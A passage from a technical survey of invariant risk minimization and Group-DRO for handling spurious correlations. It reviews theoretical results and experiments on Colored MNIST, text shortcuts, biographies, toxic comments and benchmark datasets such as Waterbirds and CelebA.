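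In classification, no algorithm can guarantee success if the core features can leave their training range, because many boundaries fit through the gap between the classes and the training data can't determine which is the true one. Linear regression is easier in this respect. Ahuja and colleagues restate a linear regression result from Arjovsky and colleagues that requires no overlap in feature values, though it does require more than 2d suitably varied environments for d-dimensional inputs.

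Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck to exclude S when C is fully informative. The bottleneck favours the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict well, where entropy measures how much information a representation carries. If C is a fair coin flip and S matches it 90% of the time, C and S each have 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 1.47 bits. Of these three options, only C has 1 bit of entropy and perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck favours it.

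The bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. If the label is noisy and depends on two core bits together, while one spurious bit predicts it better in training, a classifier that uses the spurious bit has both lower entropy and higher training accuracy than one that uses the core bits. Ahuja and colleagues therefore use both, adding a penalty on the variance of the output to the IRMv1 objective as a proxy for entropy.

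They prove that the entropy version succeeds where IRM fails if the core features are fully informative, satisfy the conditions above and stay within their training range, and if each spurious feature is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise. This is because any weight on a spurious feature adds its noise to the output, which raises the entropy without reducing the error. In a linear test problem of this type with three environments, ERM had 42% error and IRM had 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced both to zero.

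For simplicity, the theory and the penalty apply to the entropy of the output, so a hidden layer could still contain S, as it can with IRMv1.

### The direction of causation

Wang and Veitch (2022) asked in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* which kind of invariance a representation should have. One of their examples is a model, deployed in 11 clinics in Thailand, that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Room lighting affects the photograph but not the disease. Lighting and the disease may still be associated, for instance if staff leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, and that habit may vary between clinics.

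In Wang and Veitch's general set-up, a hidden spurious factor affects the input but not the label. A hidden common cause links the factor to the label, and the cause's distribution differs between environments. They prove that exactly three families of causal structure fit this description. An ideal representation, one that wouldn't change if the spurious factor changed, satisfies a different condition in each family. They derive these conditions from which variables are independent in each causal graph.

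| Causal structure | Example | Condition on an ideal representation |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the core features | Disease damages the retina | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| The core features cause the label, and the hidden common cause also affects the label directly | Review text and whether readers find it helpful | φ(X) ⊥ E |
| The core features cause the label, and the hidden common cause affects the label only through them | Disease predicted from tests of its causes and effects | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) |

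IRM is a relaxed form of the third condition. Images of birds and retinas belong to the first family, where IRM can fail if label proportions vary across environments. Suppose the core feature C agrees with the label 75% of the time. In an environment where 90% of labels are +1, an example with C = +1 has a 96% chance of having the label +1. In an environment where 10% of labels are +1, that chance is 25%. No single head on C is best in both environments, so C violates the constraint.

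Wang and Veitch tested this on the two-bit problem with four training environments. S was right for 80 to 95% of examples, and the share of +1 labels ranged from 10% to 90%. When C was +1 and S was −1, the IRMv1 logit was −0.93, so the prediction followed S. The four logits they report imply an accuracy of 42.5% in a test environment where labels are balanced and S is right 10% of the time. After they reweighted the examples so that every environment had the same label proportions, all the logits were close to ±1.1 and had the same sign as C, which gives the best possible accuracy of 75%.

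They then generated data in which C caused the label. On this data, plain IRMv1 found the right predictor, but with reweighting it output zero for every input. Wang and Veitch say that people often balance the labels before using IRM without reporting it. These results show that balancing changes which features IRM can find.

An ideal representation always satisfies the condition for its causal structure, but satisfying that condition doesn't guarantee that a representation is independent of the spurious factor.

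### Fitting every training example

Most of the theory so far assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, the measured correlations differ slightly between environments even for core features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which C is right for 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of examples in three environments instead of exactly 75%. Enforcing the IRMv1 constraint exactly then leaves only the predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty therefore has to allow small violations, and its weight should increase only as the sample size does.

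Large models have a different problem, because they can fit the training set perfectly. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples. The input is y·(μ_c + θ·μ_s) plus Gaussian noise, where μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is the spurious direction, and θ is the strength of the spurious direction. θ is 1 in the first environment and takes another value in the second. The robust error is the highest error over all θ from −1 to 1.

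Wald and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of sample sizes and values of θ, there are signal strengths and dimensions for which a suitable algorithm can, with high probability, learn a classifier with a robust error as low as desired. For the same signal strengths and dimensions, also with high probability, any learned classifier that gets every training example right by even a small fixed margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

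The proof splits the classifier's weights into a weighted sum of the training examples and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. Because there are so many dimensions, the remainder has almost no overlap with μ_c or μ_s, so it barely affects the predictions. To classify every noisy example correctly by the required margin, the weighted sum must give enough total weight to examples from the first environment, which also adds μ_s to the classifier's weights. Once the weights overlap with μ_s at least as much as with μ_c, some value of θ cancels or reverses the core signal. Some classifiers, such as μ_c, fit the training data without using μ_s, but no algorithm can reliably identify them from that data.

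The algorithm that succeeds has two stages. The first stage fits a separate classifier in each environment, using half the data. If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, these classifiers are roughly w₁ = μ_c + μ_s and w₂ = μ_c + 0.5·μ_s. The second stage uses the other half of the data to combine them, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. This gives w₂ − 0.5·w₁ = 0.5·μ_c, which removes the spurious direction μ_s. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise the data.

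This remedy provably makes the predictions invariant, but it doesn't remove the spurious feature from the representation. The second stage works on the scores from w₁ and w₂, and subtracting one score from the other leaves 0.5·μ_s, so a linear probe can still recover the spurious signal.

In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and Group-DRO had much better robust accuracy than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, both fitted the training data perfectly and lost this advantage, with IRMv1 becoming almost identical to ERM. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that Group-DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping. Wald and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on Waterbirds, using random features computed from a fixed pretrained network. A penalty meant to equalise error rates across backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000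 features, when the classifier began to fit every example. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap in error rates by 20% on average at any number of features.

### Samples, diversity and computing time

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data it takes to locate the core features. In its linear-Gaussian model, the core features occupy an unknown k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input. Each spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient that depends on the environment, plus noise. The parameter γ measures how much the average spurious features, given the core features, differ between environments. If the coefficients are the same in all environments, no amount of data can identify the subspace.

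With n examples from each of E environments, the expected squared error of the best estimator is, up to a constant,

k(d − k) / (n·E·γ²)

The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace. The rate applies once n is well above a threshold proportional to k(d − k)/(E·γ²). Well below it, no estimator's error shrinks towards zero.

The table uses d = 20, k = 4 and E = 20, so k(d − k) = 64, and sets the unknown constants to 1. The largest possible squared error is 8.

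| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for n | 3.2 | 12.8 | 320 |
| Squared error at n = 1,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0128 | 0.32 |
| Squared error at n = 10,000 | 0.00032 | 0.00128 | 0.032 |

The constants could shift all of these numbers, but the ratios suggest that halving the diversity does as much harm as losing three quarters of the data. Collecting images from a few clinics with very different habits can therefore help more than collecting many more images from similar clinics.

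The rate also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 when d = 20 and k = 4, which matches Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition E > d_e. Zhou and colleagues used only four environments in their simulations with these dimensions, but each feature was a separate coordinate and simple screening could work. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features among the four selected from 20%, as expected from random selection, to 100%.

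The estimator behind this rate may take too long to compute. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under a stated assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the core features in some problems, even though the data identify them. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Zhou and colleagues start from a prediction problem in which the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction v with few nonzero entries. They assume that exhaustive search can find v from a polynomial number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can. The assumption is motivated by work on the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden cluster in a random graph, but they don't claim that it follows from that work. They draw data from this prediction problem in two or more environments and add one spurious feature to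 each input, equal to the label times an environment-dependent coefficient, plus noise. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding the invariant direction would also find v, which contradicts the assumption.

In this construction, the added number is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between environments. The hard part is finding v among the many directions that predict nothing. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to find a core feature, and it is not evidence that deleting a known shortcut, such as the Waterbirds background, is hard. Zhou and colleagues place Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST close to a class of problems that efficient methods can solve.

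### From linear models to deep networks

The guarantees for IRM share several conditions. The relation between the spurious features and the label must change across environments in enough ways to expose every combination of those features. The core features must keep their relation to the label, which for images also requires label proportions to be stable or corrected. Training must solve the constrained problem without memorising the examples. For classification, either the core features must leave some uncertainty about the label, or an addition such as the bottleneck must exclude the spurious features that the constraint allows.

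The failure results depend less on linearity than the guarantees do. The two-bit counterexample, the example with a fully informative core feature and the causal results don't require linear or Gaussian data. Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear construction starts from Gaussian features, but the input can be any function of them from which they can be recovered, and the proof extends to other distributions that concentrate around their mean. Large networks can represent all of these bad solutions. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee for networks, but they don't show how often training produces such a solution.

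The condition E > d_e is harder to transfer to neural networks. It assumes that each new environment rules out one more linear combination of spurious features, and the nonlinear construction shows that this reasoning fails when the representation can be nonlinear. We also can't know d_e in advance, because training determines which features a network computes. The linear results apply best to a linear layer trained on frozen features, but even there they are approximate because activations aren't Gaussian. Wald and colleagues expect their result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but leave the proof to future work.

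Even if a network met every condition, the guarantee would cover only the representation that training constrains, which in IRMv1 is the logit, not the last hidden layer.

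## Experiments that set the shortcut or the groups by hand

To test how trained models behave when IRM's theoretical guarantees don't apply, researchers plant a spurious feature or resample data so that an existing one has a known strength. They then reverse the correlation at test time and measure how far accuracy falls. For Group-DRO, they use the same data to compare groups that capture the spurious feature with groups that miss it. Several of these experiments keep the representation fixed, so any gain must come from the head.

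### Colored MNIST

"Invariant Risk Minimization" introduced Colored MNIST, which earlier sections treated as a problem with two features. The actual dataset uses images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 have the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 have the label 1, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. As in the two-feature example, shape therefore predicts the label correctly for 75% of examples. Colour does so for 80% and 90% of examples in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The results below are for small fully connected networks, averaged over ten runs.

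| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered most of the test accuracy that ERM lost. Its accuracy still fell by about four points between training and test, compared with half a point for the greyscale network, so it probably still used colour a little. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also plots how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit in each environment. For an invariant predictor, these curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme values, which the paper attributes to the small number of examples there.

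This result made IRM look promising, but the experiment's design suits the method. There is one spurious feature, its strength was set to differ between environments, and the core feature, shape, leaves considerable uncertainty about the label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can choose the wrong predictor when shape is more reliable. All the layers were trainable, so colour may have become weaker in the hidden layers, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether it did.

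### Three ways to create a shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a similar test on real text, with the frozen DistilBERT encoder and linear heads described earlier. The heads had to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article was about, or whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. For each task, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways:

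- In the label-generated version, they inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun" in book reviews, before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The word agreed with the label for 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other. They first flipped 20% of the training labels, to stop the real content from dominating.
- In the confounded version, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
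- In the selection version, they inserted nothing and only chose which texts to keep. For films, 70% or 90% of the descriptions they kept were long ones of romances or short ones of thrillers.

The test texts reversed the shortcut. The inserted word always indicated the wrong label or the wrong value of the hidden variable, and the selection version contained only atypical texts, such as short romances and long thrillers.

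| Task and shortcut | ERM, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, label-generated | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Reviews, confounded | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Reviews, selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News, label-generated | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| News, confounded | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
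| News, selection | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Films, label-generated | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Films, confounded | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Films, selection | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

As reported earlier, IRM did better than ERM on the reversed texts. On familiar data it did worse in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, because the shortcut helps there. IRM's accuracy on reversed texts stayed between 64% and 84%, while ERM's ranged from 12% to 76%. The size of IRM's advantage therefore depended mostly on how heavily ERM relied on the shortcut.

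The encoder was frozen, so all of IRM's gain came from the head. On book reviews with label-generated words, the gain was 55.5 points. A similar gain from IRM or Group-DRO in a fully trainable network is therefore not by itself evidence that the method removed the spurious feature from the hidden layers.

### When the advantage shrinks

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested how much the shortcut's strength has to vary for IRM to detect it. They narrowed the gap in strength between the two environments while keeping the average the same. In the label-generated and selection versions, the average agreement was 85%, so a 20-point gap meant 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start rejecting the shortcut, and its accuracy on reversed texts tended to rise as the gap widened. This is encouraging for applications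 whose data sources differ only slightly, though the theorems on diversity suggest that such small gaps would need more data.

The amount of label noise affected ERM more than IRM. The figures below are averages over several shortcut strengths, for label-generated words and with IRM's default penalty weight of 100.

| Task | ERM, no flipped labels | IRM, no flipped labels | ERM, 25% flipped | IRM, 25% flipped |
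|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 41.2% | 67.6% | 6.1% | 67.2% |
| News | 80.7% | 73.3% | 30.9% | 80.5% |
| Films | 51.6% | 68.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |

As the labels became noisier, the real content predicted them less well and ERM relied on the inserted word. With clean labels on the news task, ERM did better than IRM, because an article's content nearly determines its topic and the shortcut added little. Much of IRM's advantage on news articles therefore came from the label noise that the researchers had added. A review's text is a much weaker predictor of whether readers find it helpful, and on that task ERM failed even with clean labels.

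The penalty weight is also hard to choose. Grunenwald and colleagues tried four values and chose 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on reversed texts in 31 of 48 conditions. A developer who doesn't know how the correlation will change has no reversed texts to tune on.

They also write that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM in this search. But in their own figures, ERM beat IRM on confounded shortcuts at all four penalty weights, at every noise level and on all three tasks. These results are averaged over several shortcut strengths, which may be why they differ from the main results. Either way, the evidence that IRM helps with confounding is weaker than it would seem from the nine wins alone.

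### Gender in biographies and actors' names

Gender is a harder case than an unrelated word like "moon" inserted into a review, because names, pronouns and other expressions throughout a biography reveal it. Grunenwald and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies, and trained heads to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. They resampled the data so that the person had the typical gender for the profession in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. Every test biography described a person of the atypical gender. They again flipped a quarter of the training labels to make the heads more likely to rely on the shortcut.

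IRM improved accuracy for all ten pairs of professions tested, from 43.4% to 78.8% on average. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar (58.4% to 85.3%). Rappers and nurses, for example, are easy to tell apart without knowing their gender, so gender was less useful to ERM. For DJs and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than its standard deviation over three runs.

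The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where ERM scored 8.4% and IRM 47.1%. The professions were balanced, so a head that did not use the text would have scored 50%. IRM's score is below that, which suggests the head still relied on gender. This experiment used a penalty weight of 1,000, ten times the default, because gender was a more diffuse shortcut than a single word.

The test with actors' names shows how an average can hide continued use of a feature. In 5% of the film reviews used for training, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. In one environment, Freeman's name always signalled a positive review and Sandler's a negative one. In the other, each name did so 85% of the time. The researchers then measured how many points of accuracy the head lost when they put the misleading name into a test review.

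| | Accuracy on all test reviews | Loss on negative reviews (Freeman) | Loss on positive reviews (Sandler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

With λ = 100, the average drop was 4.9 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM. But both names pushed the head towards predicting a positive review, so Freeman's still made it worse on negative reviews, while Sandler's now made it better on positive ones. These effects partly cancelled in the average.

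The best penalty also depended on how common the shortcut was. When a quarter of the training reviews contained one of the names, a penalty of λ = 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average loss from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

### Toxic comments

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) tested whether IRM could make the moderation of online comments fairer. It used news-site comments that human annotators had labelled according to whether each was toxic and whether it was about particular demographic groups. The comments were sampled so that the label for the group in question matched the toxicity label for 80% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The model was a logistic regression on fixed sentence embeddings from a pretrained network, so training again changed only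 the head.

| Comments about | ERM, test | IRM, test | ERM, test, attribute added to input | IRM, test, attribute added to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 40.2% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.8% |

IRM helped for three of the four groups, but much less than on Colored MNIST, and it stayed well below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated to be possible. Among comments with the same label, the average gap in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points. The predictions therefore depended less on the attribute but were still far from independent of it.

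The last two columns come from a test of whether IRM ignores the attribute. The researchers appended a number to each embedding that encoded whether the comment was about the group, so a probe could read the attribute without error. IRM's accuracy fell by only about 2 points in three cases and 6 in the fourth, while ERM's fell by between 8 and 16.

IRM instead relied at least partly on the length of the comment. Adragna and colleagues replaced the embeddings with simple word vectors and either summed or averaged the vectors in each comment. Summing keeps information about length that averaging removes. IRM scored 62.3% on the test data with sums, but exactly 50% on both training and test data with averages, as if it had found nothing stable to use.

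Length had a stable relation to toxicity across these environments, so IRM's invariance criterion gave no basis for rejecting it. But length does not make a comment toxic, and the researchers expect it to work less well as a predictor on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. Length would therefore be a spurious feature for a model that also needs to work on Twitter.

The test results are also somewhat optimistic, because Adragna and colleagues chose among 50 combinations of settings for each method partly by test accuracy. They note that IRM's creators also tuned on the test environment for Colored MNIST.

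### Natural sources as environments

The different sources of real data, such as websites, hospitals or kinds of writing, might serve as environments. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, studied this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They started with artificial data and an artificial bias, then used natural data with an artificial bias, and finally natural data with a natural bias.

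According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues found that IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were the genres of a large collection of sentence pairs. It did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Genres such as spoken conversation and fiction may differ in many ways but not much in the correlation that matters. Constructing better environments requires already knowing the bias, which removes one of IRM's advantages over Group-DRO. Dranker and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a more naturalistic description of the problem.

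### Groups that miss the spurious feature

Group-DRO faces the same difficulty more directly, as the two-feature example showed when the environments served as its groups. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) compared groups that each contain a single combination of label and spurious attribute with groups that mix these combinations, in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*.

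A small example shows how the choice of groups can make Group-DRO fail. Suppose a label Y and a spurious attribute S are both 0 or 1, and there are two groups of training examples, each with S = 0 for half its examples. In the first group, half the examples with S = 0 have Y = 0, and all those with S = 1 have Y = 1. In the second group, all the examples with S = 0 have Y = 0, and half of those with S = 1 have Y = 1. S then equals Y for 75% of the examples in each group, and therefore in any weighted mixture of the two. Group-DRO can only choose the weights of this mixture, so it can't make S uninformative.

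The researchers built groups with similar conflicts from real data. On CelebA, they put all 1,387 blond men in a group with 48,749 non-blond women. Group-DRO couldn't give more weight to the blond men without also giving more to 35 times as many women who fitted a different correlation. On MultiNLI, a language inference data set in which words like "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions, they mixed sentence pairs with different negation words and labels. On a data set of tweets labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful, they grouped tweets by the writer's dialect, ignoring the label. The table gives the test accuracy for the worst combination of label and attribute.

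| | ERM | Group-DRO, correct groups | Group-DRO, mixed groups | Corrected method, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, Group-DRO did about as well as ERM. The CelebA predictions evidently still depended on gender, so the representation must still have contained it.

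The corrected method, group-conditional DRO, weights individual examples as well as groups. It periodically sorts each group's examples by loss and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. It upweights a smaller fraction of the examples in large groups, to avoid emphasising the majority. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have high losses, so they can gain weight even when the rest of their group does not.

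This worked well on CelebA but reduced average accuracy there to 89.3%, compared with 95.8% for Group-DRO with the same groups. The researchers also formed groups without annotation, by clustering the tweets into eight sets by their sentence embeddings. With these groups, Group-DRO scored 32.8% on the worst combination, slightly below ERM, and the corrected method scored 45.1%. But they still used the correct groups to choose among trained models, so the corrected method still needed annotation.

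### Groups inferred from a biased model

Other methods infer groups from the mistakes of a model that relies on the spurious feature. A common approach splits the training data into a majority, where the spurious feature gives the right label, and a minority, where it doesn't, and treats the two as environments for IRM. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) worked out two conditions that such groups must meet, assuming that the core and spurious features are independent among examples with the same label.

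They call the first condition falsity exposure. It requires that any function of the spurious features that has the same relation to the label in every group be unrelated to the label overall. Otherwise, that function looks invariant and IRM keeps it. The other condition, label balance, requires every group to have the same label proportions. If the proportions differ, a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint can't be independent of the spurious features given the label. This parallels Wang and Veitch's finding about label proportions, but for inferred groups.

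Splitting the data into majority and minority groups can reveal one spurious feature but miss another. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a small black patch to Colored MNIST images, in one of two corners. In training, colour matched the label for 90% of the images and the patch's position for 70%. Colour is the stronger shortcut, so the split separates images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour doesn't. The patch's position matches the label for 70% of the images in both groups, so it appears to be as stable as the digit's shape.

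Their own method sorts the images by the biased model's output and keeps dividing them until that output no longer predicts the label within any group. It then reweights the images to balance the labels. In the test images, neither colour nor patch was correlated with the label. The table shows IRM's accuracy when the researchers chose the settings using data like the test data.

| Groups given to IRM | Familiar data | Test data |
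|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| True majority and minority | 80.1% | 63.9% |
| New method, with a learned biased model | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| New method, with the true spurious features | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Same as above, with labels deliberately unbalanced | 79.3% | 59.4% |

Both conditions made a practical difference, but the hidden patch doesn't fully explain why the majority and minority split failed. The shape gives the right label for 75% of the images and the patch for 70%, so the best predictor using only these two would follow the shape whenever they disagreed and score 75%. The network scored 80.1% on familiar data, so it must also have used colour. The groups did expose colour, so training had not found the solution that the theory describes.

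The choice of settings affected accuracy almost as much as the groups did. When Chen and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on data like the training data, training with the inferred majority and minority groups gave a test accuracy of 50.6%, the same as ERM, while the new method reached 62.5%.

They also trained language models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the assumption that sentences sharing many words must agree. With settings chosen on familiar data, ERM scored 64.9%, IRM with the usual split 65.4% and IRM with the new groups 69.1%. The usual split violated label balance, since the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. But correcting the balance alone did not help, as accuracy was then 63.9%.

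Chen and colleagues prove that, with an ideal biased model, their method's best predictor is independent of the spurious features given the label. Like the results on IRMv1, this guarantee applies to the output and does not establish what a hidden layer contains.

### Choosing the attribute that defines the groups

People often define groups by the attribute on which they have noticed unequal performance. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using a design based on a real problem with chest X-rays. A diagnostic model had worked better for one sex, and balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women.

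Alloula and colleagues reproduced this pattern in four data sets. In each, an attribute such as sex divided the population into two halves. A second, spurious attribute agreed with the label for 95% of the training examples in one half and 80% in the other. In the test data, the label and the two attributes were independent of one another.

| Data | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute |
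|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Odd or even digit | Background colour | Digit colour |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| Online comments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

They trained models with Group-DRO, with resampling that draws equally from every group, and with two methods that change the model's structure or representation. They ran Group-DRO and resampling with 15 group definitions each. The next table averages these two methods' results and compares accuracy between the two halves of the population.

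| Groups defined by | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious attribute alone | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random assignment | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Spurious attribute, second attribute and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping the X-rays by pacemaker and diagnosis thus reduced the gap between men and women more than grouping them by sex. Grouping by the second attribute alone worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by the spurious attribute alone wasn't enough either, because changing the proportion of patients with pacemakers does not change how often those patients have the disease. The group definition has to include the label, as it did in the correct groups for the tweets but not in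 the groups based on dialect.

Alloula and colleagues explain the differences by how closely reweighting each set of groups can bring the training data to the unbiased data. They measured the remaining distance as a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.527 for the original data and did not change with groups based on the second attribute, with or without the label. It fell to 0.113 with groups based on the spurious attribute and label, and to zero when the groups also included the second attribute. Across the data sets, the correlation between this distance and performance on unbiased data had a magnitude between 0.73 and 0.97. The calculation requires knowing the spurious attribute and the test distribution, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

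Errors in the group labels hurt performance less than defining the groups wrongly. With correctly defined groups, performance began to fall when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. Even with half of them wrong, accuracy on the worse half of the population was 74.1%, above ERM's. Splitting the correctly defined groups further at random made little difference.

CFair, one of the other two methods, comes closer to deliberately removing information, because it trains the representation to look alike across groups for examples with the same label. When the groups came from the second attribute on MNIST, CFair reduced the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, by up to 0.14 compared with ERM. Making the representation insensitive to the wrong attribute did not stop the model from relying on the background colour.

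## Benchmark results on existing data sets

On existing benchmarks, Group-DRO usually raises worst-group accuracy when it is given the correct groups, but simpler ways of balancing the same groups often do nearly as well. IRM has rarely beaten well-tuned ERM except on Colored MNIST.

### Group-DRO's original results

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group-DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard settings until the training loss was almost zero. They repeated the comparison with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and again with early stopping. The table gives test accuracies.

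| Settings | Data | ERM, average | Group-DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group-DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
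| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with standard settings, Group-DRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds and by less than a point on MultiNLI, and matched it on CelebA. The Waterbirds gain contradicts their statement that Group-DRO brought no improvement in this setting.

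With these settings, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group, which leaves Group-DRO almost no loss to correct.

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% for every blond man in the training set, so the loss in that group is 0.001. If Group-DRO's step size for the group weights is 0.1, one update multiplies the group's weight by about 1.0001, and doubling it relative to a group with no loss would take about 7,000 updates. A larger weight would not help much, because the gradient on each of these images is only about a thousandth of its maximum. The network may have memorised the 1,387 blond men from incidental details and still use gender to classify new faces.

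A strong penalty or early stopping prevents this perfect fit and so lowers training accuracy. Under ERM, accuracy falls mostly in the small groups, because they hardly affect the average. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for Group-DRO. This trade-off in accuracy between groups is enough to explain why the two methods' results differ, though early stopping may also affect which features a network learns.

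Comparing the methods at equal regularisation exaggerates Group-DRO's benefit, because regularisation made ERM worse on the image data. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, Group-DRO still had a large lead. It reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM.

Part of that lead on Waterbirds came from the adjustment for group size described earlier. With the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group but by only 1.0 point in the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

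### Simpler ways to balance the data

Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training with examples drawn equally from every group. This gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below Group-DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ERM.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Discarding examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for Group-DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs.

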